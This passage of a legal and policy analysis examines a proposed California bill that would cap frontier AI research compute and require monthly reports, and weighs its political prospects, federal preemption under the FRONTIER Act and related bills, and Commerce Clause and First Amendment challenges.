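Pollsters have had almost no time to ask about Becker's bill, and the polls on SB 1047 show how much support can depend on the wording of the question. In August 2024, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 70% of Californians supported SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support when its question mentioned fines on small start-ups and companies leaving the state.

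A more recent poll, released by an advocacy group, covered only the California congressional district of Republican Jay Obernolte. It found that 56% of his constituents opposed his efforts to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk, according to Gizmodo. The question was about keeping existing laws, which people can support without wanting the state to decide how much research a company may do.

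### Competition from the ASSURE Act

Becker's bill also has to compete for attention with Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, now Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), which would put outside evaluators inside AI companies. The Secure AI Project and Encode sponsor both bills. Under AB 1, the state would assign the evaluators, and developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, according to Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

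AB 1 would also expand SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control like those in the summer of 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report such an incident, or an hour if lives were at imminent risk. CalOES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

This closely matches Becerra's list, so a governor who wanted to keep those promises could sign AB 1 and leave Becker's bill for later. Legislators who worry about slowing the industry could likewise vote for stronger oversight but not for a cap.

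Becker could also improve his bill by borrowing AB 1's definition of a large frontier developer, which is one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue. His bill would then cover start-ups that spend that much but have no revenue.

Becker will probably have to drop part of his bill. Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047 and independent audits from SB 53 before either bill reached the governor. The power to cap research is the most vulnerable part of Becker's bill, because it would burden companies the most and Becerra has not asked for it. The monthly reports are much safer, because they extend the kind of disclosure Newsom has already signed into law and would be useful even if CalOES could not act on them.

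## Federal law and the courts

If Becker's bill becomes law, Congress could still override it or a court could block it. The monthly reports are the provision most likely to pass the Legislature, but also the one that a federal bill introduced in July 2026 would most clearly displace. The federal bill does not mention limits on computing power, but those limits would be harder to defend in court because they would affect research done in other states.

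### Why an executive order is not enough

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The Constitution, an act of Congress, or a regulation that an agency issues with authority from Congress can override a state law. A president's instructions to federal officials cannot do so by themselves. Congress has not passed a law on how companies develop frontier models.

President Trump's order against state AI laws, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, depends on lawsuits. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" state laws for the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). A law on that list stays in force unless the Justice Department sues and a judge grants an injunction, which can take considerable time, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation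 Task Force*.

Mondaq's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* lists the grounds the task force may use. The task force can argue that existing federal regulations preempt a state law, which would be difficult with Becker's bill because no federal regulation covers the same ground. It can also argue that a state is unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce, which is a more serious threat, though AI companies could make that argument on their own.

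The Justice Department appears to have first tried to invalidate a state AI law under the order in April 2026, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued Colorado over a law against algorithmic discrimination, and the department asked to join the case. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because the law allowed some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Nothing reported about Becker's bill would support a similar claim.

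The Colorado case shows that a lawsuit can weaken a law before a court decides whether it is constitutional. A federal court paused enforcement, and Colorado legislators took up a bill to remove the law's audit and disclosure requirements and delay the law until January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026).

In its March 2026 framework for AI legislation, the White House also asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. But the administration has since adopted one idea from the states, outside safety audits. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported. That would make it awkward for federal lawyers to argue that outside checks are an unreasonable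 burden.

### The FRONTIER Act in July

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released in June 2026. The draft would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate AI model development (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*) for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Becker's bill regulates little else, so almost all of it would have been on hold during that time. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its "sweeping preemption" made it worse than nothing as written.

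Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause before introducing the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the number given in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risks and how developers manage them
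- audits and verification by anyone other than the developer
- reports to government about safety incidents

The monthly reports required by Becker's bill would very probably fall under the first item, which covers disclosures about the practices a developer uses to reduce catastrophic risk. A developer's risk mitigation share describes one of those practices. California could argue that the share spent on serving customers is unrelated to catastrophic risk, which might save that line of the report but would not save the lines CalOES needs.

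Independent verification would almost certainly be blocked too. The second item includes checks on whether a developer has complied with any rule on developing or training AI that relates to reducing catastrophic risk. It applies to checks by any "person other than its developer", which could rule out inspections by CalOES as well as by private evaluators.

Section 9 does not mention limits on computing power. An order to keep research below 60% of a company's chips, reserve a minimum share for risk mitigation, or delay internal deployment would regulate the company's conduct without requiring it to disclose information or give outsiders access. Congress would therefore leave California able to set limits but without its main ways of checking whether companies obeyed them. The state could still rely on whistleblowers, and on subpoenas under laws that do not single out AI developers, but Bonta's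 dispute with OpenAI shows how little a subpoena can produce.

A developer could still challenge the limits by arguing that they conflict with the rest of the Act. A federal statute preempts a state rule if a company cannot obey both, or if the state rule obstructs Congress's purpose. Obeying both would be easy here, so the dispute would be about Congress's purpose. Under Section 8, the Commerce Secretary could restrict the development or internal use of a model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders would lapse within 45 days and final orders within 90, unless the Secretary renewed them with a new finding. A company could argue that Congress had balanced safety against progress, and that California was upsetting that balance by restricting research on much weaker evidence.

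California's best answer is that Congress listed what states could not do and did not include what this bill does. The sponsors' explanation, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, supports this reading by stating that the clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies". Section 8 also states that it is the exclusive means of restricting models on these grounds only for federal officials. Courts give more weight to a statute's text than to a summary, and here both favour the state. California would probably win this argument, though no court has considered one like it.

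Section 9's effect on the Becker bill may depend on what "new" means. If it means duties created after the federal law, the clause might not apply to a Becker law already in force. If it means duties beyond those in the federal law, passing the bill early would not help. The sponsors' summary supports the second reading, because it describes the clause as aimed at statutes such as SB 53, which was already in force.

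In return, the July bill would have given California broader incident reporting. It counted any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. State attorneys general could also have opted in to receive reports. But Section 9 set no later start date for preemption, while large developers would have had at least a year to publish their safety frameworks and hire auditors. During that year, companies might have had neither state nor federal duties. AVERI, the auditing nonprofit, asked for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Encode, one of the sponsors of Becker's bill, called the July text a step in the right direction but said important issues remained.

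### The later federal bills

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and the new version does not preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. Becker's reports and limits should survive it because each would add to what federal law requires. The remaining risk is a dispute over which state laws count as "stronger". A monthly report on computing power is clearly stricter than no such report, but if a federal regulator later required a similar report with different categories, a company could argue that California's was different but not stronger.

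Obernolte does not formally support the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking. Any deal to win back his support might also restore some preemption.

Hashim and colleagues say the same about two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by three House members. Neither would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is closer to Becker's bill. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast capabilities grow or limit the "inputs" to developing frontier models, which would naturally include computing power. If the center capped research at 30% of a company's chips and CalOES capped it at 20%, the company could comply with both by staying below 20%.

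Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, California could have its own limits in place a year before the federal ones.

| Federal proposal | Becker's reports and outside checks | Becker's limits on computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Displaced for three years | Displaced for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Very probably displaced | Probably survive |
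| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Should survive | Should survive |
| MONITOR Act | Should survive | Should survive |
| SAFE AI Act | Should survive | Should survive, alongside any federal limits |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | At risk, but no text published at the time | At risk, but no text published at the time |

According to a Reuters report described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate majority leader John Thune has held talks with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on an AI bill. Their draft would create a duty of care for developers and override state AI laws.

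All these proposals will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first. Democrats will then control Congress, which makes broad preemption of state laws less likely. But Trump would have to sign any federal law, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override his veto. His administration has asked for preemption, so Congress might have to accept it to get his signature on a federal safety law. Becker's bill is unlikely to take effect before 2028, which leaves at least a year for such a deal.

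### Regulating research in other states

Even if Congress does nothing, a developer could argue that California is regulating commerce beyond its borders. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long held that this power also limits what states can do on their own.

The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), about a California law that bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere had to change their barns or give up a large market. The Supreme Court rejected the pork producers' challenge by five votes to four.

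*Ross* settled that a state law is not automatically invalid because it has large effects in other states. The main concern is whether the law discriminates by favouring the state's own businesses over outsiders. But courts can also strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The pork producers also lost on that test, but the justices in the majority disagreed about why. Five of the nine justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. This makes it hard to predict how the test would apply to a costly safety law.

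Becker's reporting duty should easily survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. It would treat Texas and San Francisco developers the same, and preparing a report would cost companies this size little. The figures would cover chips in other states, but reporting them would not restrict what a company does there.

The limits are more vulnerable. In the earlier example, CalOES ordered Tamarack, a hypothetical developer, to move 40,000 of its 500,000 chips from research to risk mitigation. Suppose Tamarack has its headquarters in San Francisco and 400,000 of its chips in Texas. Most of the chips it had to move would probably be in Texas, and the research might never lead to a sale in California. The law in *Ross* controlled only what people sold in California, even though it changed how farmers worked elsewhere. The Court distinguished it from laws that directly regulate transactions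 in other states by people with no connection to the regulating state.

California's best answer is that Tamarack is closely tied to the state, because its executives decide there how to use the chips and its engineers start many of the computing jobs from there. The limits would also heavily burden California's own industry rather than protect it. The state would argue that the law has local benefits because an AI system could cause a disaster in California wherever its chips are.

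That answer is weaker for a developer with no offices in California. Legislators could bring the limits closer to the law in *Ross* by banning the sale in California of any model whose developer exceeded them, but the ban would not cover a company that kept its models in-house. The delay to internal deployment is easier to defend when the engineers waiting to use the model are in San Francisco, because the state would be regulating what people do inside its borders.

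Courts are already hearing versions of this argument. In its Colorado lawsuit, xAI claims that the state is regulating companies outside its borders and burdening interstate commerce, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A ruling against Colorado wouldn't bind courts in California, but developers would cite it.

### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies from censorship and from some requirements to speak. The legal test a court applies largely determines how hard it is for a state to defend a reporting requirement.

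| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The report is not commercial speech, or takes in contested opinions | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech generally | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going much further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case | Factual, uncontroversial information about goods or services | A reasonable link to the state's interest, and no undue burden |

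California lost under the strictest test in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), brought by Musk's social media company. State law required platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and misinformation. A unanimous panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that the company would probably win, rejecting the state's argument that the law was purely a transparency measure. According to AEI's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024), the court reasoned that because these subjects are "intensely debated", the state was making companies take positions on them.

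The state has had more success defending AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued over it too, arguing that the law compels speech and takes trade secrets. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) called the law modest but said the case was worth following for the constitutional arguments it previews.

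On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block AB 2013. In the ruling, quoted by Reason (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the strict scrutiny xAI wanted, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The ruling was preliminary, and the judge cautioned that xAI could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", the Institute for Law & AI reported.

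xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Bonta told the court in July that the summaries were "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A supporting brief in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) asked it to go further and use the lenient *Zauderer* test. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected a decision later in 2026. That decision will be a much better guide to Becker's reports than Bernal's ruling, because it will bind federal trial courts in California.

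Becker's reports differ from those in *X Corp.* because nobody has to express a view on extremism to calculate the share of chips that a company uses to serve customers. The risk mitigation share is easier to challenge, because researchers disagree about what counts as safety work. A developer that considers its instruction-following research vital to safety could object to publishing a figure that leaves it out. California's best answer would be to define the category precisely and let companies publish their own figure and explanation beside the official one. The official figure would then show how many chips fit a legal definition, not whether the company is safe.

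California would have more trouble showing that Becker's reports are commercial speech than showing that training data disclosures are. Customers have an obvious reason to ask about training data, because it affects what a product can do, but few choose a chatbot based on its developer's research budget. The reports' main audience is CalOES, which would use them to set limits, though California could argue that businesses also want to know whether a supplier takes safety seriously.

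A court applying strict scrutiny would probably accept preventing a loss of control over AI as a compelling interest. But a developer could argue that publication is unnecessary because a confidential report would give CalOES everything it needs. The state could reply that the public must be able to judge whether CalOES is doing its job. The publication requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. The reporting duty would probably survive either of the two less strict tests.

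Confidentiality would not completely remove the problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided the month before *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, even though the assessments would have been confidential. A requirement to report chip use confidentially would be much easier to defend, because it would not make companies judge other people's speech as that rule did.

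### Are the limits a restriction on speech?

A limit on computing power restricts what a company does with its machines, and states can regulate business conduct even when this makes speech more expensive. CalOES would not dictate what a developer's models could output. A free-speech challenge to the limits therefore looks weaker than a challenge to the reports, although no court has ruled on a limit like this.

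Developers do have one useful precedent in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Because of an exemption, only a few large papers paid it. A developer could argue that chips are to AI what paper and ink are to newspapers, and that a law aimed at about five companies singles them out in the same way. California's best answer is that Minnesota had no good reason to treat the press differently from other businesses, while only a handful of companies can build the models this bill is about. The state would have a stronger case if the limits covered only automated AI research, where the danger is supposed to lie, rather than all research and development.

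### If a court blocks part of the bill

A developer would probably ask for a preliminary injunction soon after the bill became law, as xAI did with AB 2013. A judge could block the reports and leave the limits in force, or the reverse. Legislators can prepare for this with a severability clause, which tells courts to keep the rest of a law in force if they strike down one part.

That clause would do little to protect the limits if CalOES lost the figures it needed to set them. The bill could also require developers to send the same figures to CalOES in confidence if a court blocks publication. This fallback would protect the state if it lost a free speech case, but not if Congress passed a law like the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which covers disclosures to a state as well as to the public.
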